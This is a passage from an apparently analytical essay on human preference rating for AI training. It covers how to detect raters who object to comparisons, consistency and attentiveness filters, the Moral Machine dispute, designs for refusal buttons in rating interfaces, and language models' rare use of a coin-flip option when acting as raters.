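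With a sample of 490, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 10 per cent is about 2.7 percentage points, so the number of hidden rejections could plausibly be between 720 and 1,240. The real uncertainty is greater if a few raters supply most of the objections, so the sample should include many different raters.

### Whether the stated reasons are accurate

A list of reasons can lead raters to give a reason they didn't have when they answered. A rater who clicked B in a hurry may not have thought about whether ratings should settle the matter until he read that option, and he may pick it because it sounds better than admitting he had no opinion.

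Leaving a reason off the list also affects the results. Frey and Pirscher's list had no box for people who could not afford to pay more. They point out that hardly anyone wrote this in the free-text box, but the students in the sample might still have ticked a box for it. A developer can reduce both problems by first asking raters for a reason in their own words, then showing the list in random order.

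The list might also influence later choices. Frey and Pirscher randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of their survey. One version showed the reasons from the start, and the other showed them only after a bid of zero or above 40 per cent of the product's usual price. Average bids did not differ significantly between the two. This is only partly reassuring, because more than half of the respondents bid enough on the first question to bring up the list, so most people in both versions had seen it by the second question. A rater who makes hundreds of comparisons also has far more time to learn from the list than someone answering four questions.

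People can also sincerely give a reason that did not drive their choice, as when a rater picks B and then looks for an explanation that fits it. The developer can check some explanations against behaviour. For example, if a rater says that no reply would be acceptable, the developer can show them a well-written third reply.

Some developers already collect explanations in the rater's own words, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer3-Preference. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, required one for every item. Raters submitted their labels, preference and explanation before they saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses, so the comparison could not steer their first judgment. The researchers also had a language model flag explanations that were too vague. They reviewed raters with many flags and, if they confirmed that the work was poor,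 removed the rater's entire contribution. This is a sensible defence against carelessness, but it could also catch an objector who writes "neither of these is acceptable" forty times, because the explanation hardly varies and says little about either response.

### Why paid raters may keep quiet

Survey respondents have little to lose by objecting, but raters may depend on the work. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied outsourced data work on three platforms operating in Venezuela and at a company in Argentina. They examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 workers, along with managers and clients. One set of instructions began with a statement that the client valued workers' individual opinions, and ended with "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid."

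The platform workers could not send feedback to the clients who set the tasks. They earned about $20 a week on average, and if a platform banned them before they reached the withdrawal minimum, they lost what they had earned. One woman with diabetes relied on the work to pay for her insulin. Miceli and Posada report that workers usually did not choose their tasks, even when they objected to them on ethical grounds.

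A worker labelling hate speech said he thought a Latin American reader would find a call to kick Latinos out hateful, but he expected the client to disagree and mark his work as wrong if he labelled it that way. This is an objection to the criterion, and it doesn't show in the labels if the worker follows the client's definition. Workers also wrote one another guides to difficult tasks, with tips on avoiding bans. If ticking an objection seemed risky, they would soon use such guides to warn one another against it.

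Other research suggests that the problem goes beyond these platforms. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) notes that some platforms let clients keep work they have rejected, and that workers cannot take legal action if clients use it. Besides fear, deference to clients can keep workers silent. According to *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), workers often assume that the client knows best and try to judge as the client would. The full-time annotators in *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) rarely questioned the power of managers and clients to shape their understanding of the data. Workers who have adopted the client's view may have no objection to report, even if they would have objected as ordinary members of the public.

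Workers may also not know in advance what they object to. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of people who handle harmful content, one worker realized only after seeing a violent fight that they never wanted to do tasks showing injuries. A form completed only at recruitment would miss such objections, which is a reason to ask during the work.

Objections do surface where workers are more secure and have someone to talk to. At the Argentine company, which paid regular salaries, workers were uneasy about a project that required them to photograph their own identity documents, and they questioned their managers about it. But Miceli and Posada found that concerns raised there passed through layers of management and hardly ever reached the client.

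This evidence all comes from interviews, fieldwork and documents, and most of it concerns labelling rather than comparing chatbot replies. It gives good reason to expect that paid raters will under-report their objections, but it doesn't show how many do. A developer could make objecting safer by paying raters the same whatever reason they give, and by not showing the reasons to whoever scores their work. The form should also take the same time to complete whichever box the rater ticks. If objecting opens another page of unpaid questions, raters will learn to say that one reply was better instead.

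To measure the effect of fear, the developer could promise a random half of the raters that only an outside researcher will see their reasons. If 14 per cent of these raters report an objection and only 6 per cent of the others do, the 8-point gap is an estimate of the share of raters who hide an objection out of fear. The estimate would be too low if some raters did not believe the promise.

Randomised response, a survey technique for sensitive questions, needs less trust. Each rater privately tosses a coin. On heads he answers "yes" whatever the truth, and on tails he says honestly whether he objected to the task. Nobody can infer an objection from a single "yes". If a share p of raters objected, the expected share of "yes" answers is

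0.5 + 0.5p

so 60 per cent answering "yes" implies that 20 per cent objected. The protection costs precision. With 500 raters the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. It also prevents the developer from labelling individual comparisons, because the method shows how common objection is without identifying who objected.

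## Finding objectors from their answers alone

Most feedback data record what raters chose but not why, so anyone looking for objectors must rely on patterns in the choices. Economists have faced the same problem with choice experiments, which are the surveys most like pairwise rating because they ask people to choose repeatedly.

### Choosing the status quo every time

Most choice experiments include an option to leave things as they are, and some respondents pick it every time. Economists call this serial nonparticipation, a term that also covers always picking the option with the most or least of some feature.

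*Serial Nonparticipation in Repeated Discrete Choice Models* (von Haefen, Massey and Adamowicz, 2005) analysed a Canadian mail survey about managing forests where woodland caribou live. Each of eight questions offered the status quo and two alternative futures. The futures differed in caribou numbers, wilderness area, recreation limits, forestry jobs and the respondent's income tax. Of the 429 people who answered all eight questions, 88 (about 20 per cent) chose the status quo every time.

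Chance alone would not produce so many. Respondents chose the status quo about 60 per cent of the time overall. If each person had chosen it with that probability on every question, only about seven of the 429 would have done so eight times in a row.

Some of the 88 may have been protesting. A respondent who refuses to trade caribou against jobs has no way to say so, and choosing the status quo is the closest option to abstaining. But someone who considered all sixteen futures and found none worth the tax would return an identical form, as would someone who found the questions difficult and used the status quo as a shortcut.

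Von Haefen and colleagues added a separate process to their statistical model for people who opt out of the exercise. When the model assumed that people with the same age, sex, education and income had the same tastes, this addition raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 205 points. When the model let tastes vary from person to person, including how much people liked the status quo, the addition raised it by only 15 points, and the researchers judged the comparison ambiguous. Ordinary differences in taste could therefore account for most of the improvement in fit that had seemed to come from modeling opt-outs separately.

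In the simplest model, the median value of a plan for more caribou and wilderness was about minus $33 if the analyst counted respondents' tendency to choose the status quo as a real preference, and $105 if not. The survey had no question about respondents' reasons, so the researchers could not say which treatment was right. They recommended exit questions for future surveys.

Other research suggests that protest is part of the explanation. Bonnichsen and Ladenburg note that earlier choice experiments linked a bias towards the status quo to protest attitudes about payment. But protest probably doesn't explain all of it. Five of the surveys that Mørkbak and colleagues pooled used only choice experiments. In those five, debriefing questions identified between 3 and 12 per cent of respondents as protesters, well below the 20 per cent who always chose the status quo in the caribou survey. The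 surveys covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough.

Raters usually have no status quo option, so the nearest equivalent to always choosing it is always choosing the option with the most of one feature. For example, a rater might pick the refusal every time.

### Testing whether raters agree with themselves

Serial nonparticipants are suspicious because they always give the same answer, while Ghafouri and colleagues look for raters whose answers change when they should stay the same. They sort responses into four classes and treat each class differently.

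| Class | What it is | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Very different scores for the same item, where a preference is implausible | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
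| Measurement artifact | The answer reflects a fault in the measurement | Signs of confusion, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real attitude, though perhaps a loosely formed one | Answers stay stable across tests | Use for training |

Four tests have been proposed for checking whether a rater answers consistently. A temporal test repeats the same item on a later occasion, and a framing test rewords the item without changing its meaning. An order test swaps the positions of the two replies. A cross-item test checks whether a rater's answers to different items about the same value are consistent with each other.

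For choices between two replies, the score on the first three tests is the share of repeated items on which the rater gives the same answer. Someone tossing a coin would score about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, two ratings count as the same answer if they are within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests cannot detect a rater who consistently applies an unusual interpretation of the criterion.

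The researchers applied these ideas to two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored the replies of various chatbots. The researchers found 683 pairs of near-duplicate items that the same person had scored, and in 136 of them (20 per cent) the scores differed by at least 15 points. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical replies. In the others, the rater may have liked one reply better.

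The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, including one rater's scores of 89 and 15 for the same accurate answer about burying a geocache. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They classed four pairs as measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. They considered the last pair a genuine but unsettled preference, with scores of 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement.

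Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this as evidence that the classes are meaningful, but they had decided the class partly by the type of content, so some of the association was inevitable. The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at pairs where the scores disagreed.

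The other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were chosen because they were borderline. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning, and in the other four they judged one prompt to be more harmful.

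For pairs of prompts judged equivalent, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For pairs in which one prompt was judged worse, raters scored the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 8 per cent of comparisons. Altogether, 78 of 673 comparisons (11.6 per cent) were strongly inconsistent. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and some raters may reasonably have disagreed.

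This scheme has no class for objection, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim it is exhaustive. "Measurement artifact" comes closest, since an objector is reacting to the question. But the researchers identify artifacts by signs of confusion, and an objector may understand the task. He will therefore usually end up in one of the other three classes, depending on how steady his answers are.

### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

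To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from all that rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

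The researchers report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their appendix describes simulated panels of five raters. Panels from the consistent half gave a different label from panels drawn from everyone for 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so for 11. Seventeen is only 11.3 per cent of the 150 prompts, so the 18.6 per cent figure may combine the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is about 18.7 per cent, or it may use a smaller set of prompts. Either way, the choice of raters changed a substantial number of labels.

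This doesn't show that the new labels were better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering or weighting improves reward models "remains an open empirical question".

The ratio also doesn't measure whether a rater would repeat an answer. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about self-harm 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, a variance of 14. Another treats a worried parent's question differently from a request for methods, and scores the same prompts 20, 90, 50, 100 and 40, a variance of 920. If the expected variance is 900 for both, their ratios are 0.02 and 1.02, yet each might give the same scores again next week. The second rater has a lower average, 60 against 94, only because she draws distinctions. Differences like this could produce some of the correlation between inconsistency and leniency even if raters' answers were stable.

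A filter based on the ratio would also keep some objectors. A rater who thinks nobody should score prompts about abortion, and who enters 100 for all of them in protest, has a ratio of zero on that theme, so he would rank among the most consistent raters in the data.

### Three objectors and forty comparisons

An invented example shows how the tests treat people who express the same objection differently. Ines, Jonas and Mara all believe that paid raters should not decide how an assistant answers moral questions. Each has to compare 40 pairs of replies to such questions, and in every pair one reply answers the user and the other declines. The form has no way to opt out, so Ines clicks at random, Jonas always picks the reply shown first, and Mara always picks the reply that declines.

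The 40 comparisons are 20 pairs, each shown twice. The developer repeats ten pairs in the same order and ten with the replies swapped. The reply that declines comes first in half of the comparisons.

| Rater | Same reply chosen, order unchanged | Same reply chosen, order swapped | Refusals chosen | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | About 5 of 10 | About 5 of 10 | About 20 of 40 | No opinion |
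| Jonas | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 20 of 40 | Careless |
| Mara | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 | Firm preference |

Ines's score on the unchanged pairs is what Ghafouri and colleagues expect from someone with a non-attitude, though she has a strong opinion about the task. Jonas passes the same test perfectly, but the swapped pairs show that he chooses by position, not by text. The developer would probably conclude that he isn't reading. Mara passes both tests. She would also pass a framing test, since rewording the user's request would not change her choice, and a cross-item test, since she favours the refusal on every topic.

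Conditions here favour the tests, because half of the comparisons are repeats. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 5 to 8 per cent, with at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. Even with ten repeats, a random clicker has about a 5 per cent chance of giving the same answer eight or more times. More repeats would make this rarer, but would not change how the developer reads any of the three patterns.

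The developer is right that Ines's and Jonas's clicks don't show which reply is better. Excluding them does little harm to the comparison of replies, although it hides the objection. Keeping Mara's clicks does more harm. Suppose there are 100 raters. Seventy accept the task and choose the refusal 40 per cent of the time, and the other 30 are objectors, ten of each kind. If everyone is included, the refusal gets 28 votes from the raters who accept the task, 5 from those like Ines, 5 from those like Jonas and 10 from those like Mara, for a total of 48 per cent.

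If the developer removes everyone who fails a consistency test, the refusal gets 38 of 80 votes, or 47.5 per cent. The filter has removed two thirds of the objectors, but the refusal's share is almost as far from 40 per cent as before. A developer who saw only the test results would think the data were clean.

### Filters that score each rater

Many developers go beyond repeat tests and estimate the overall quality of each rater. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method for people who compare replies while using a chatbot, where the developer cannot easily repeat questions. One reply comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's reply more often, while a careless user should choose each about equally. The formula is

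P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a user who picks the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons has an estimated η of 1, and one who picks it in 25 has an estimated η of 0. Cai and Li estimate attentiveness for all users together, then train only on answers from users with higher estimates.

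Ines and Jonas would both score about zero, provided the developer randomises the order of the replies. Mara's score would depend on which model wrote more of the refusals she saw, which is unrelated to her attention. Suppose 20 of her 50 comparisons include one refusal, and she picks it every time. In the other 30 she judges carefully and picks the stronger model 22 times. If the weaker model wrote 15 of the 20 refusals, she picks the stronger model 27 times in total, and her estimated η is about 0.17. If the stronger model wrote 15 of them, the same behaviour leads her to pick it 37 times and gives her a perfect score of 1.

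Cai and Li found that keeping only the top 80 per cent of users improved the trained model. In one experiment, its win rate against the original model rose from 58 to 64 per cent. But the 400 users were simulated, with attentive choices coming from a reward model and careless ones made at random. The experiment shows that the filter works when inattention is the only reason for an unexpected choice, because none of the simulated users objected to the question or sincerely preferred the weaker model's style.

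Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, compared three common ways of scoring raters to filter out spammers, using two datasets from real people. In one, 123 raters judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and earlier researchers had labelled 19 of them as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them labelled as spammers. Two of the scoring methods, Cohen's kappa and CrowdTruth, give higher scores to raters who agree with others. The third, MACE, estimates how likely each rater is to give the correct answer instead of spamming.

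The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority and left the spammers in. On the crowdworker survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the safety ratings, MACE and kappa did slightly better than keeping everyone, but only when they removed a small share of raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5 per cent, because removing more moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters.

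They also found that most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who did stand out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random, so Jonas resembles a typical detectable spammer more than Ines does. Some raters labelled as spammers might even be objectors, since earlier researchers based the labels on behaviour and attention checks. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some of these labels may be wrong.

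A filter based on agreement can also rank raters in the opposite order from a consistency test. If most raters prefer the refusal in 16 of the 40 pairs, Mara agrees with the majority 16 times, and Ines, who clicks at random, agrees about 20 times. The filter then ranks Mara below Ines, even though Mara passed every consistency test.

More recent methods try to distinguish systematic disagreement from spam. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model that does this well in simulations, though it can struggle when too few members of a minority have rated an item. Such a method would protect a group of raters like Mara from exclusion by treating their refusals as the group's real opinion of the replies, which is wrong in her case.

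### Clues that remain

A developer can still look for patterns that fit objection better than carelessness or taste, such as unusual behaviour limited to certain prompts. A careless rater should be careless about recipes and abortion alike, but Jonas might judge recipes carefully and click on the first reply only for moral questions. Overall quality scores hide this difference, so the developer needs to compare each rater's behaviour across topics.

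Ghafouri and colleagues' results support looking at topics. In PluriHarms, the inconsistency ratio varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008). Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained very little of this variation, so there was no obvious type of person to screen out.

A developer who checks many raters on many topics will also find some striking patterns by chance. If the order of replies is random, an ordinary rater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the first reply in all ten comparisons on a topic. With 500 raters and 20 topics, there are 10,000 chances for this to happen, so about ten such runs will occur even if nobody objects. A long run could also come from a rater who knows nothing about the topic.

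The developer can get better evidence by changing the terms of the question. It could show Mara the same pairs again with a note promising not to use her answers for training. If she then chooses between the replies on their merits, instead of keeping to the refusal as a cautious rater would, she probably objected to the use of the ratings. Giving the note to only a random half of raters would show how many answers change on a second viewing without it.

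The developer must keep this separate from an ordinary framing test. A different answer suggests an unstable preference if only the wording changed, but may reveal a stable objection if the terms changed. A developer who treated the promise as a change of wording would class Mara's new answers as constructed preferences.

If the form has a comment box, comments are the most direct clue that a rater rejects the question. A rater might explain, unprompted, that "people shouldn't be voting on this." A language model could search thousands of comments for similar remarks, and a person could then read the matches. But many raters write nothing, and those who fear losing work are unlikely to complain.

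Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding test questions with known answers and recording how long raters take. Both could help separate objectors from spammers. If a rater answers the test questions correctly and spends a normal amount of time on most tasks, erratic answers on one topic are probably not spam. Time spent on the disputed topic is harder to interpret, because an objector may recognise the kind of question at once and stop reading.

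Even a good pattern will flag many raters who are not objectors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters object, and a pattern appears in the answers of 60 per cent of objectors and 10 per cent of everyone else. The developer would flag 30 objectors and 95 other raters, so only 24 per cent of those flagged would be objectors. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones by asking raters for their reasons. Until then, it makes more sense to send the flagged raters a debriefing question than to relabel or delete their answers.

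## Changing the question so that raters can refuse it

Patterns in data already collected are hard to interpret because the form gave raters no way to reject the question. A developer can reword the question or add an option to refuse it, then see whether the answers change. Psychologists have argued about such changes in research on self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine dispute

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) described an online game that collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a self-driving car about to crash. One group would die if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and players clicked the outcome they preferred. The game had no button for declining. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The researchers estimated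 how much each factor affected whom players spared, averaging over the others. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the game could not show whether people wanted the car to ignore features such as sex altogether, because every choice favoured somebody. In their first study, they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. About half, chosen at random, saw only two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option,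 97.9 per cent chose it.

People were randomly assigned to a version, so the two figures describe the same population. At least about 86 per cent of people would save the women if forced to choose and pick equal treatment if allowed (87.7 + 97.9 − 100). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 87.7 per cent majority becomes a score gap of about 2. A reward model trained on the forced answers would therefore score saving women far above saving men, although almost everyone in the sample population would prefer the car to treat men and women equally.

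People might have chosen the third option only because it didn't mention killing. In their second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). Lawfulness was the exception, since 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

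The third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Most respondents (89.9 per cent) chose the first car. This is weaker evidence than the other two studies provide, because this question also forced a choice between two fixed sets of features. Respondents could not, for example, choose a car that would spare children but ignore social status.

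In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine's designers conceded that players could not say outright that age should be ignored, but pointed out that players could ignore it themselves. Each scenario varied at least two factors, so a player who thought age irrelevant could decide based on the other factors. If millions had done so, the results would have shown no preference for the young.

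They also objected to the wording of the third option. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds kind, but the same policy could be described by saying that the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray's second study used wording between the two, and on half of the questions the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The change of sample could explain some of that drop, since the first study used quasi-representative samples from two countries and the second used an American online panel.

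Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that players could open after thirteen decisions. It had one slider for each factor, and the midpoint meant treating both groups alike. Each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference from those decisions. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally remained. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equal treatment, in line with the weak preferences in the game. The results clearly conflicted only on status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but mostly asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

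The sliders have their own weaknesses. Only players who agreed to explain their decisions saw them, and people who have just spent thirteen rounds saving children may want to look consistent. The starting positions also pulled players towards their earlier answers, although the results were similar when the researchers counted only players who had moved the slider in question.

The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Both sets of data indicate that most people want the car to ignore gender and status, though the forced choices were misleading about status. The two sides also agree that people want to save more lives. They still disagree about age, where the result depends heavily on how the researcher words the option to refuse.

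### What a refusal leaves undecided

The option "treat them equally" leaves open what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people who choose this option want impartiality, which the paper defines as not letting the victims' personal features influence the decision. Equality can mean something more, such as giving each person the same chance of survival. If a woman is in the car's path and the car can avoid her only by hitting a man, a rule of always staying on course is impartial because it ignores who they are, but it gives the woman no chance of survival.

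An impartial car still needs a rule for deciding what to do, so the researchers replaced the vague third option with three specific ones: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. All 102 participants saw each rule in dilemmas about age, gender and status. They chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant choosing at random and 61 per cent when it meant alternating. They chose it 90 per cent of the time in dilemmas about gender and 74 per cent in those about status, but only 41 per cent in those about age, where they chose to save the child the other 59 per cent of the time.

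Support for ignoring age fell as the option became more explicit about the consequences, from 77 per cent for "treat equally" to 61 per cent for deciding whom to kill without considering personal features and 41 per cent for a concrete rule. The samples differ and the last is small, so these figures don't establish a precise trend. Paulo and colleagues also say that the results on age are hard to compare. On gender, large majorities chose the impartial option however the researchers worded it, so it is much safer to say that people reject distinctions by gender.

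A refusal in a rating task is incomplete in the same way. If the rater who objects to the frightening message presses a button marked "neither", the developer learns what the assistant should not send, but not whether the rater wants it to decline, ask what has happened, or offer to help with a calmer message. The rater may not have thought about it, and he might be less inclined to choose "neither" once he sees the alternative.

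### When an extra option changes the result

Adding a way to refuse the question does not always change the results. The American panel that accepted contingent valuation in 1993 also recommended that surveys offer "would not vote" alongside "for" and "against". In *Referendum Design And Contingent Valuation*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1998) compared answers with and without this option. When they counted "would not vote" as "against", the option did not change the split between "for" and "against", the estimates of willingness to pay (WTP), or the construct validity of the results, meaning how well they fitted theoretical predictions.

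The finding depends on how they counted these answers. Suppose a programme gets 50 votes for and 50 against without the option, and 50 for, 35 against and 15 "would not vote" with it. Counting the 15 as "against" keeps support at 50 per cent, but dropping them raises it to 59 per cent (50 out of 85).

More generally, let a be the share of people who choose A when they are free to refuse, d the share who refuse, and q the fraction of those refusers who would have chosen A if forced. Then

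share choosing A when forced = a + qd

If the analyst counts refusals as votes for B, the result with the option is a, so adding the option changes the result by qd. This change is close to zero if few people refuse, or if nearly all the refusers would have chosen B. The second condition appears to have held on balance in the valuation survey. Voting against and not voting both leave things as they are.

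Neither condition holds in Bigman and Gray's question about men and women. Almost everybody takes the extra option, and most of them would have saved the women if forced to choose. There is also no sensible way to count the people who take the extra option, because treating men and women equally resembles neither killing men nor killing women.

Most rating tasks are closer to the second case in that they have no status quo option, so a developer has nowhere sensible to count a refusal. It shouldn't count as a vote for a reply that declines the user's request, since someone who objects to the task may not want the assistant to decline. How many raters would refuse probably depends on the topic. For a comparison of two recipes, d may be so small that the extra button changes nothing.

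The valuation survey's result is also about totals. It shows that an analyst can recover the old estimate by counting "would not vote" as "against", but it doesn't show that people who would not vote think the programme is worth less than it costs. The eagle watcher might well choose "would not vote", and counting her as "against" would misreport what she thinks of eagles even though it would keep the estimate steady.

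### Buttons that mean two things

Rating interfaces that let raters refuse a question often give the refusal the same label as another judgment. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare 1,500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems while seeing the correct answer. The raters could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". Under the instructions, they could use the last label only when both answers were wrong or malformed, or when they could not judge the item reliably.

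The first part of that label is for raters who confidently judged the answers, and the second is for raters who had no verdict. Raters used it for 8.3 per cent of pairs, about 124, and the published figures don't show how many meant each part. The researchers counted it as half a win for each side, as they did with ties. This did little harm in their study, because they were only checking whether human judgments matched an automatic score, and people have little to object to in problems with a known answer. For requests about abortion or self-harm, the same label would combine raters who found both replies poor, raters who didn't understand the request, and raters who thought nobody should be scoring it.

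*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer interface, used in a project to train models on a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Three senior scholars compared models' replies to 150 prompts. They chose "Tie" when both replies were of similarly high quality and "Both Fail" when neither was adequate. Across three comparisons of models, they chose "Both Fail" 14 to 19 per cent of the time. If "Tie" had been the only alternative to picking a winner, those failures would have looked like equally good replies.

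However, the scholars often disagreed on individual prompts. Fleiss' kappa for their agreement over the four labels was 0.14, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three had helped to develop the framework, yet they used "Both Fail" at very different rates, so clear definitions do not guarantee that raters will choose the same label for the same reason.

Their results allow a rough version of the third-reply test, which separates an objection to the prompt from a judgement that both responses are bad. Two of the comparisons had one model in common, so the scholars saw the same prompt again with one of the two replies changed. For one scholar, 81 per cent of the prompts marked "Both Fail" in one comparison got the same mark in the other. For the other two scholars, the figures were 5 and 13 per cent. A scholar who repeats the mark may be objecting to the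 prompt, but may also be applying a stricter standard or seeing models that fail in the same way. Sencar and colleagues favour the explanation that the models fail in the same way, and these scholars had little reason to object to the prompts because they had written them.

The buttons below are a draft that keeps the main possibilities apart. Nobody has tested them.

| Button | When the rater should press it | What happens next |
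|---|---|---|
| A is better, or B is better | One reply serves the request better | Next comparison |
| Equally good | Either reply would do | Next comparison |
| Both are bad | A good reply is possible, but neither of these is one | A writer supplies a third reply |
| I can't decide | The request is unclear, the rater lacks the knowledge, or each reply is better in its own way | The rater ticks which of these applies |
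| I don't accept this comparison | The rater would refuse however good the replies were | The rater sees the list of objections |

The rater with the frightening message would press the last button and then tick "Neither reply should be given, however well written". A rater who found both messages merely clumsy would press "Both are bad". The form should then ask anyone who objects what the assistant should do instead, because the refusal alone doesn't show this.

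A developer who also wants to know which reply is less bad can add a second question: "If the assistant had to send one of these, which should it be?" In the case of men and women, this would have recorded both the near-universal wish for equal treatment and the lean towards women. The second question has to be optional, because forcing objectors to answer would bring back the original problem.

### Offering a coin flip to a language model

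Some developers use language models as raters, and a refusal option may not work on them as it does on people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The options were patient A, patient B or flipping a coin. People given the same kind of question chose the coin far more often than any of the models did, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that chose it most often.

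The models still rarely chose the alternative when the researchers replaced the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", so the word "coin" does not fully explain the low rate. The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The replacements have quite different meanings, and "neither deserves" comes closest to rejecting both options.

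Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had flipped the coin. None of the four had chosen the coin before training, but afterwards all of them chose it roughly as often as people did, though usually in different cases. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had.

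The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Later models may behave differently, but a developer would still need to check before relying on their refusals. A model rater that almost never presses "I don't accept this comparison" could easily be picking one of the two texts out of habit, so its low refusal rate is poor evidence that people would accept the question. One check is to include some pairs that human raters have often refused and some they have almost never refused, and see whether the model mainly refuses the first group.

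### Training raters to use the developer's rule

A developer can try to make raters answer a question in the intended way instead of letting them refuse it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules, then compared short stretches of driving.

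Even when the points are agreed, people can compare two paths in more than one way. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. On path A it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends up seven moves away. On path B it makes three moves straight towards the goal and collects nothing. Path A is better on points collected so far, which the researchers call partial return, because it has scored −1 and path B has scored −3. But the best possible final score is 42 after path A (−1 − 7 + 50) and 44 after path B (−3 − 3 + 50). Path B therefore has less regret, which measures how much a path loses compared with the best possible play. An algorithm designed for people who judge by partial return will make wrong inferences from the choices of people who judge by regret.

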